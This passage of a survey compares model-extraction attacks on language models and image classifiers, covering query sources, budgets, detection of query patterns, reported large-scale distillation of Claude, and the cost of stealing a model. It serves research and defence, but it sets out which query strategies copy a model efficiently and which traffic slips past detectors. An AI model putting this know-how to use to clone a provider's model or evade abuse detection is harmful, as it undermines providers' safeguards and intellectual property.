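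The next table gives average accuracy on six standard tests, then fidelity. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two answers. On the scale they used, identical answers score 1, unrelated ones score around 0, and negative values are possible.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% / 0.343 | 61.1% / 0.337 | 60.5% / 0.139 |
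| SODA | 60.9% / 0.344 | 61.1% / 0.338 | 61.4% / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% / 0.337 | 61.1% / 0.073 | 56.3% / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% / 0.350 | 59.1% / 0.349 | 57.7% / 0.350 |

Model Leeching had the highest accuracy at 100 queries and the lowest at 10,000, where the two fixed-pool attacks led. QEDKS had the highest fidelity throughout, but its lead was negligible until the other attacks got worse.

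Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 raised accuracy for only one attack, SODA, and by less than a point. This is probably because the substitute was already a capable assistant from the same family as the victim. SeqKD goes through its data once in groups of 32, so with 100 queries it adjusts the weights only three or four times. The scores in the first column are therefore probably close to those of the substitute before the attack, which Liu and colleagues don't report. QEDKS's fidelity hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 queries, which may mean that its copy answered much as the substitute had from the start. These results don't show that 100 queries are enough to copy a language model.

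The fall in fidelity for SeqKD and SODA shows up as repetition in their copies' answers. At 100 queries, about 12% of the four-word sequences in the answers repeated earlier ones in the same answer. At 10,000 queries, the figure was 46% for SeqKD and 41% for SODA. Accuracy held up because five of the six tests are multiple choice, and the researchers scored these by checking which option the model gave the highest probability, without having it write anything. It is unclear why more data led to so much repetition.

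The scores in the table reflect more than the queries, because the attacks also train differently. Two further attacks, LoRD and GAD, sent the victim the same pool prompts as SeqKD and SODA, yet at 1,000 queries the four ranged from 55.8% to 61.1% in accuracy and from 0.148 to 0.338 in fidelity. QEDKS also went through its data twice and changed the weights in steps ten times as large as SeqKD's. When Liu and colleagues ran SeqKD in another part of the study, apparently with the same models and budget, it scored 58.3% and 0.374. A difference of two points between attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

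The accuracy tests also favour the pool, because it contains training questions from the datasets used for five of the six tests. As a result, almost 9% of the pool prompts resemble test questions. The pool has no questions from the sixth dataset, TruthfulQA, on which QEDKS scored highest of the six attacks (33.9%, against 31.8% for SeqKD), though the gap is small for a test of 817 questions.

With another pair of models, QEDKS led by a wide margin. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the substitute was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not yet trained to act as an assistant.

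| Attack, 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.019 |
| SODA | 57.7% | 0.043 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 0.142 |

A base model has more to learn from the victim's answers, including how to answer questions. It may have learned this better from the answers to QEDKS's questions, but QEDKS's heavier training may equally explain the result. Training on both sets of prompts with identical settings would help distinguish the two explanations.

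### Copying one skill

QEDKS was designed to extract domain-specific knowledge, which general tests mostly do not measure. In *MapSteal*, Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) tested QEDKS on medicine and cybersecurity and compared it with their own method, in which the victim model proposes what to ask next.

MapSteal starts with a set of questions about the domain. It stores each query as a record with fields for the subject, the aspect of it, any special condition, the information sought and the decision it would help with. The victim model answers the question and also generates new records. A question about the symptoms and diagnosis of multiple sclerosis might lead to one about the same disease during pregnancy. MapSteal discards invalid and duplicate records, turns the rest into questions, and divides the query budget among the starting questions so that no single one uses it up.

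The substitute plays no part in choosing the questions. Li and colleagues had reason to distrust its mistakes as a guide to what to ask. When they reworded 179 medical questions that a substitute had got wrong, it got 129 of them right, so most of the errors didn't show a lack of medical knowledge. EvoKD, another method in the comparison, does choose its questions based on the substitute's weaknesses.

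The victim was GPT-4.1, and the attack was limited to about 500 questions. The substitutes were Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on three medical tests, then on three cybersecurity tests.

| Substitute | Before training | EvoKD | QEDKS | MapSteal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30.9% / 70.7% | 31.4% / 64.4% | 34.2% / 74.2% | 36.0% / 73.6% |
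| 4 billion | 45.2% / 76.6% | 46.0% / 75.7% | 47.8% / 77.7% | 48.9% / 78.1% |
| 9 billion | 49.9% / 77.3% | 48.8% / 77.4% | 52.1% / 80.5% | 52.3% / 80.3% |

Li and colleagues report the models' scores before training, so the effect of the queries is visible. QEDKS and MapSteal added between one and five points, and were always less than two points apart. EvoKD's results varied widely between runs, and it made the smallest model distinctly worse at cybersecurity. No attack in the table draws on a fixed pool, so the experiment can't show whether 500 existing medical questions would have worked as well.

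More queries can also help more predictably when an attack targets a single task. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, tried to copy a model's ability on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using randomly chosen questions from that task. Scores rose steadily with the number of queries and then levelled off. Their training method, LoRD, levelled off after about 87% fewer queries than ordinary training on the answers. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where the aim was to copy general ability, LoRD scored almost four points below SeqKD.

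An attacker who wants to copy one skill can list its components, check progress with a test and stop when the score no longer rises. General behaviour has no such list of components, and a copy can improve at medicine while its letters, jokes and computer code stay the same. An average over six tests would hardly show this unevenness.

### What is on-distribution for a chatbot

An image classifier has a fairly clear range of normal inputs. For a digit classifier, a photograph of a dog is off-distribution. A general language model accepts any text, and people use it for contracts, homework and poetry, so a real user might send almost any sensible prompt. Even a string of random words is a valid input, though few users would send one.

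"On-distribution" therefore has to be defined relative to a particular use. For someone copying medical knowledge, a question about a drug interaction is on-distribution and a request for a sonnet is not, although the victim routinely handles both. For someone copying general behaviour, the best available standard is the mix of prompts that users send, so collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M are valuable. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity on another 3,000 prompts from their own pool. These prompts were on-distribution for SeqKD and largely off-distribution for QEDKS, but QEDKS still scored higher.

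A set of prompts can also be unusual even if each prompt is ordinary. Liu and colleagues ran three detectors on groups of 50 queries, and two of the detectors flagged every group from QEDKS but at most 5% of the groups from SeqKD. One follow-up question on a medical topic is normal, but 50 closely related ones don't look like traffic from 50 customers. The pool prompts pass because most of them are ordinary traffic.

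### What laboratories have reported

The companies that make large language models usually call extraction "distillation". Their public statements are the main evidence of which prompts well-funded copiers use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main subjects |
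|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Later figures were much larger. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

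The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory that month. They named six companies and listed subjects including software engineering, mathematics, legal work, writing and customer service. They also described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

In February, Anthropic described the prompts as repetitive in structure and focused on a few valuable abilities. Any one of them could pass for a normal request, but variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times. This looks more like copying a handful of skills with prompts written for the purpose than copying everything Claude does with a sample of ordinary conversations.

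The September accounts also describe natural queries. The Hacker News (2026), in its story on Anthropic's accusations, lists harvested user exchanges among the methods. ClawBeat's summary of that story mentions companies that fed Claude conversations between users and their own models, sent customers' requests to Claude without telling them, or bought transcripts from resellers. A company with a popular chatbot has prompts that show what its own customers want, which no public pool can match. If a purchased transcript already includes Claude's answers, the buyer doesn't need to send any queries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

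These are accusations by a competitor and by its government, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Its February statement doesn't measure how much the resulting models gained from Claude or how closely they match it. Academic experiments can't easily provide those measurements. The largest budget in Liu and colleagues' benchmark was 10,000 queries, less than a thousandth of the volume that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. An exchange in a coding session can also contain far more text than a question from a pool, because it includes files and tool results.

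## Which query source wins at which budget

Published scores alone cannot show which query source is best, because the attacks also differ in many other ways. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attacks can be compared fairly only if the attackers start with the same knowledge. They sorted the 47 attacks on image classifiers that they examined by the kind of data the attacker has (four options), the form of the victim's output (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients) and whether the substitute has the victim's architecture. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 settings. No setting contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter contained none. Few papers stated their assumptions, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of them from the experiments.

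Most experiments use fewer than 50,000 queries, and attacks that send real images rarely go much higher because they run out of images. Data-free attacks usually take millions of queries, at least 100 for every image in the victim's training set. Very few experiments use between 50,000 and 100,000 queries, or between 500,000 and a million. Comparing a generator's published score with a public pool's therefore often means comparing a budget of 20 million queries with one of 50,000.

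Different groups report very different scores for the same attack. Truong and colleagues reported 88% to 90% accuracy for DFME on CIFAR-10, but Nguyen and colleagues got 59.1% when they reran it. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.1%, while *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports 40.6%. This range of about 50 points is wider than most gaps between query sources.

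### Disputes over "data-free" and "original data"

Researchers also disagree about what to call the attacker's data. Some reserve "original data" for the exact images that trained the victim, while others include any image from the same source. If a researcher splits a dataset in half, trains the victim on one half and queries it with the other, the queries are original data only under the second definition. Oliynyk and colleagues chose that definition because the unused half is still much closer to the victim's training data than images from another collection would be.

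"Data-free" has at least three meanings. In the strictest sense, the attacker uses no real data at any stage. The auditors adopted a looser sense, in which the substitute never trains on real data but a generator may have. They reasoned that many attackers download generators trained on real images and so use real data indirectly. Zhu and colleagues apply the term more broadly, to any attacker without samples of the victim's task. Their "data-free" attack sends the victim photographs from ImageNet. Most other researchers would call this a public-pool attack.

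Studies disagree about whether the same query images match the victim's training distribution. Many query a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 photographs. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat these as in-distribution because the two datasets share a source, while Mei and colleagues use them as an example of out-of-distribution queries. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, avoid some of this confusion by asking only whether the queries share subject matter with the victim's training data, and note that queries related to the task usually work better.

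Comparisons within a single study avoid many of these problems, but the query budgets still matter. If one source beats another with fewer queries, the result also applies to an attacker with the larger budget, who can stop early. If it uses 500 times as many queries, the extra queries alone may explain why it won.

### Augmentation against public images at 50,000 queries

The cleanest comparison comes from a study of defences, *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), which ran four attacks on six undefended classifiers, with 50,000 queries each. The attacker received probabilities and used the victim's architecture. One attack sent existing images chosen independently of the victim's training data, as in *Knockoff Nets*. The other three augmented seed images, one with Papernot and colleagues' method and two with variants by Juuti and colleagues. The table shows task accuracy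 and includes only the better of Juuti and colleagues' two variants for each victim.

| Victim's task | Victim | Original augmentation | Better variant | Existing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.0% | 38.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 28.6% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 5.3% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 80.4% | 6.8% | 21.5% | 65.1% |
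| Objects (Caltech256) | 80.0% | 12.5% | 29.5% | 74.6% |

Existing images won on all six tasks, by half a point on clothing and by about 45 points on everyday objects. The largest gaps were on the two tasks with at least 200 classes. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also found augmentation usable on digits and clothing but not on CIFAR-100, where the copies reached only about 5% of the victim's accuracy.

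This is a fair test of accuracy, although the substitutes for the four photograph tasks started from pretrained weights, which probably helped them learn from unrelated photographs. When the victims returned only labels, the accuracy of the attack with existing images fell by 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on birds. The bird substitute would still have been at least 41% accurate, about twice as accurate as the best substitute trained on augmented queries and full probabilities. The study did not measure transferability, which Papernot and colleagues designed their augmentation for.

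A badly chosen pool can reverse the result. Kariyappa and colleagues sent 60,000 handwritten digits to a clothing classifier, and the copy reached 47.3% accuracy. Augmenting 100 clothing images over six rounds, which takes about a ninth as many queries (6,400), gave 62.7%.

On the other three tasks, querying with photographs from another dataset did far better than augmentation, but it also used about eight times as many queries. The gap was widest on traffic signs, where photographs reached 89.9% and augmentation 12.8%. Augmentation started from 100 seed images there, only two or three for each of the 43 kinds of sign. On house numbers, augmentation reached 17.2% and uniform noise 77.7%. Kariyappa's group attributes such failures to the altered images being too similar to their seeds.

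### Adding a few relevant images to a pool

An attacker with some relevant images can also send them unaltered or mix them with a public pool. Mei and colleagues tested both options while checking whether an attacker could evade their defence. The table shows accuracy against undefended victims that returned probabilities, with the number of relevant images in brackets.

| Victim's task | Pool | Pool alone | Relevant images alone | Both |
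|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 clothing images | 97.2% | 91.9% (600) | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 60,000 digits | 48.7% | 73.9% (600) | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 CIFAR-100 images | 87.1% | 70.5% (5,000) | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 49.3% | 33.2% (5,000) | 61.7% |
| Flowers | 15,620 indoor scenes | 82.4% | 51.8% (500) | 85.9% |

For clothing, 600 relevant images beat 60,000 digits by 25 points. On the other tasks the pool did better, but with 10 to 100 times as many queries. The test may also understate the value of the small sets. If every substitute made 50 passes over its data, as in the main experiment, those trained on small sets had far fewer weight updates.

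The mixture did best on every task. Adding just 600 clothing images to the digits raised accuracy by 32 points. An attacker who has both kinds of image can therefore use them together, though these tests don't show whether altering the relevant images first would have helped more.

### Public images against trained generators

Mei and colleagues ran two generator attacks on the same victims. DFME received probabilities, as did the attack with pool images, while DFMS received only labels.

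| Victim's task | Pool images | DFME | DFMS, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| Clothing | 48.7% | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 52.3% | 68.7% |
| Flowers | 82.4% | 64.1% | 67.1% |

The generators won on four of the five tasks, but Mei's group reports that they used 20 million queries, hundreds of times as many as the pool attack. (The paper also says the pool attack used 6 million, which conflicts with its own list of 15,620 to 60,000 images.) The four wins show that a generator can make up for a poor pool, but not that it uses queries efficiently. The pool's win on flowers is stronger evidence because photographs of rooms produced a better copy of the flower classifier than either generator did, with roughly a thousandth of the queries.

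Khaled and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider range of victims, which classified house numbers, traffic signs, birds and the images in the two CIFAR datasets. They gave *Knockoff Nets*, which queries with public images, at most 50,000 queries. DFME and MAZE, which generate their queries, got 20 million each. All three attacks saw the victim's output probabilities. Despite its much smaller budget, *Knockoff Nets* produced the most accurate copy for most victims, including copies with 92.8% accuracy on traffic signs and 82.0% on CIFAR-10. Poor settings for the generators might explain this result, given how much DFME's scores vary between research groups.

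Zhu and colleagues compared six attacks that use no images from the victim's own dataset. The victims and substitutes were ResNet-18 networks, and the victims returned probabilities. The victims were 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% accurate on CIFAR-100. E³ is Zhu's own attack, and SPSG, like CloudLeak, alters public images.

| Attack | Source of queries | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
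| DFME | Generator trained from scratch | 20 million | 40.6% | 7.3% |
| IDEAL | Generator trained from scratch | 250,000 to 300,000 | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| CloudLeak | Altered public images | 500,000 | 87.7% | 53.9% |
| SPSG | Altered public images | 5 million | 88.1% | 62.4% |
| Marich | Selected public images | 100,000 | 90.7% | 69.5% |
| E³ | Selected ImageNet images | 100,000 | 94.4% | 72.3% |

The two attacks that sent unaltered images did best with the fewest queries. E³ uses a language model to measure how similar the names of ImageNet's categories are to the names of the victim's classes, then samples more images from the closer categories. Choosing images this way takes no queries, but the attacker must know the class names.

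On CIFAR-10, the selection added only 0.37 points over random ImageNet images, so random images would have scored about 94% and still beaten the other five attacks. However, ImageNet does suit this task well.

Most of E³'s lead over Marich probably came from training. One part of its training method is temperature scaling, which makes the victim's probabilities more even so that the substitute also learns from the unlikely classes. If $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the new probability is

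$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 4$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. The attacker can make this change without the victim's raw scores. The E³ method also starts training on smaller, randomly cropped images.

The same study also compared training methods using 50,000 queries from the victim's own distribution. Ordinary training gave a CIFAR-10 copy with 91.6% accuracy, and E³'s training gave 95.5%. A four-point difference between two query sources could therefore disappear if both attackers trained equally well. E³ did slightly worse with twice as many ImageNet images, which suggests that relevant images are still the better queries when an attacker has plenty of them.

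Stronger generators were available than the ones in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, E³ matched the accuracy of Rosenthal and colleagues' CaBaGE with 1/200 as many queries. On CIFAR-100, the better version of E³, which skips the small images, reached 74.9% accuracy, while CaBaGE reached 76.0% with 10 million queries. The victim models differed, so it remains unclear whether a good generator overtakes public images once the attacker can make millions of queries.

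### The leading source at each budget

The next table covers deep image classifiers. A source counts as the leader only if it beat another on the same victims without using more queries. "Task images" means the attacker has at least some real images that suit the victim's task, and "neither" means the attacker has neither these nor a public pool. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested this way.

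| Queries | Attacker has | Task accuracy | Fidelity | Transferability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Task images | Unaltered task images, against a poor pool | – | – | Mei and colleagues |
| Under 1,000 | Unrelated pool | – | – | – | – |
| Under 1,000 | Neither | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000–10,000 | Task images | Augmentation, against a poor pool | – | – | Kariyappa and colleagues |
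| 1,000–10,000 | Unrelated pool | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000–10,000 | Neither | Pretrained generator | – | – | Shi and colleagues |
| 10,000–100,000 | Task images | Unaltered task images if plentiful, otherwise a public pool | – | – | Zhu and colleagues; Orekondy and colleagues |
| 10,000–100,000 | Unrelated pool | Public pool | Public pool | – | Khaled and colleagues for accuracy; Pal and colleagues for fidelity |
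| 10,000–100,000 | Neither | – | – | – | – |
| 100,000–1 million | Task images | Generator guided by seeds, against an unguided one | Augmentation, against line searches from noise | – | Kariyappa and colleagues for accuracy; Juuti and colleagues for fidelity |
| 100,000–1 million | Unrelated pool | Public pool | Public pool | – | Zhu and colleagues for accuracy; Pal and colleagues for fidelity |
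| 100,000–1 million | Neither | Pretrained generator | – | Pretrained generator | Shi and colleagues |
| Above 1 million | Task images | Generator guided by seeds, against an unguided one | – | – | Kariyappa and colleagues |
| Above 1 million | Unrelated pool | Unsettled | – | – | Khaled and colleagues; Mei and colleagues |
| Above 1 million | Neither | Generator trained on disagreement, against one without that guidance | – | – | Truong and colleagues |

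Some query sources lead only because they were compared with a weak alternative. Augmentation leads between 1,000 and 10,000 queries because digits were poor queries for a clothing classifier, and an attacker with varied photographs might do better with those. The table omits Shi and colleagues' 30-query attack because its queries added little to the copy's accuracy.

Fidelity and transferability have few entries, largely because the studies of defences measured accuracy. Juuti and colleagues' results suggest that augmentation would give the best targeted transferability when the attacker has seeds, but on traffic signs their augmented attack used about 50 times as many queries as the attack that used only real images.

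There is little published evidence on which query source works best below 1,000 queries. This gap matters for practical attacks because some deployed systems set limits that low. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI systems by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, in which outsiders could not query most of the models. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, but some systems allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, and some fewer than 100.

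For text classifiers, Wikipedia sentences worked better than random words at every budget that Krishna and colleagues tested. No query source was consistently best on the language-model benchmark. The main exception to the advantage of real data is simple models with few parameters, because an attacker can solve for their weights using computed inputs alone.

### The cost of 20 million queries

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 67,349 queries to a sentiment classifier would cost $62.35. Dividing the cost by the number of queries gives about $0.93 per 1,000. At that price, 20 million queries would cost

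$$20{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{\$62.35}{67{,}349} \approx \$18{,}500$$

The same calculation works for other published prices, although they apply to different services.

| Price | Per 1,000 queries | 50,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Emotion API, 2018 | $0.10 | $5 | $10 | $2,000 |
| Google's minimum, 2016 | $0.50 | $25 | $50 | $10,000 |
| Google's text service, 2019 | $0.93 | $46 | $93 | $18,500 |
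| Face service in *Knockoff Nets*, upper price | $2.00 | $100 | $200 | $40,000 |

These prices are all at least seven years old. A generator attack would now cost roughly 20,000 times today's price per 1,000 queries, and a typical attack with public images would cost roughly 50 times that price. The generator attack costs 400 times as much whatever the price per query.

Oliynyk and colleagues point out that query fees don't include the cost of training the substitute or finding a suitable architecture and settings. Computing time adds to the generator's disadvantage, since DFME took about five times as long to run as E³ on the same graphics card in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

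### Validation queries and the price of seeds

An attacker often needs labelled examples to choose training settings or decide when to stop. Getting those labels from the victim also uses queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting these queries in the budget, as Jindal and colleagues did, but many papers report only the queries used for training.

Leaving out validation queries can change which source appears to win. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments on pairs of sentences, 39,270 Wikipedia queries gave a copy with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the same number of random-word queries. If the Wikipedia attacker had also sent 39,270 validation queries while the random-word attacker used fixed settings, the Wikipedia attack would have used 78,540 queries in total. With that many random-word queries, the copy reached 70.6%. Few attackers would validate on such a large set,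 and Wikipedia would lead again if both attackers did so. But attacks with similar reported budgets can easily differ in how many validation queries they left out.

Seeds can have a similar effect because they cost money but do not count as queries. In Kariyappa and colleagues' experiments, 100 real images reduced the number of queries that a generator needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy:

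| Victim's task | Without seeds | With 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 30 million | 1.25 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million |
| Clothing | More than 30 million | 2.5 million |
| House numbers | 1.25 million | 675,000 |

If $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are the queries needed without and with seeds, $p$ is the price of one query and $n$ is the number of seeds, the seeds save money as long as each costs less than

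$$\frac{p\,(Q_0-Q_1)}{n}$$

At $0.93 per 1,000 queries, this limit is about $266 for a traffic sign but about $5 for a house number. If each suitable image cost $10, the attack with seeds would cost about $2,200 instead of $27,800 for traffic signs. For house numbers it would cost more, about $1,600 instead of $1,200, even though it needs barely half as many queries.

With smaller budgets, images can easily cost more than queries. In the CIFAR-10 test by Mei and colleagues, using 5,000 relevant images took a tenth as many queries as using the public pool, but gave a less accurate copy. At $0.93 per 1,000 queries, this saves about $42, so the relevant images would be cheaper only if they cost less than one cent each.

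Mei's group argues that an attacker with plenty of data like the victim's could train a comparable model without querying the victim. Zhu and colleagues note that such an attacker still has to collect the images, so using the victim to label them may save little compared with established labelling methods.
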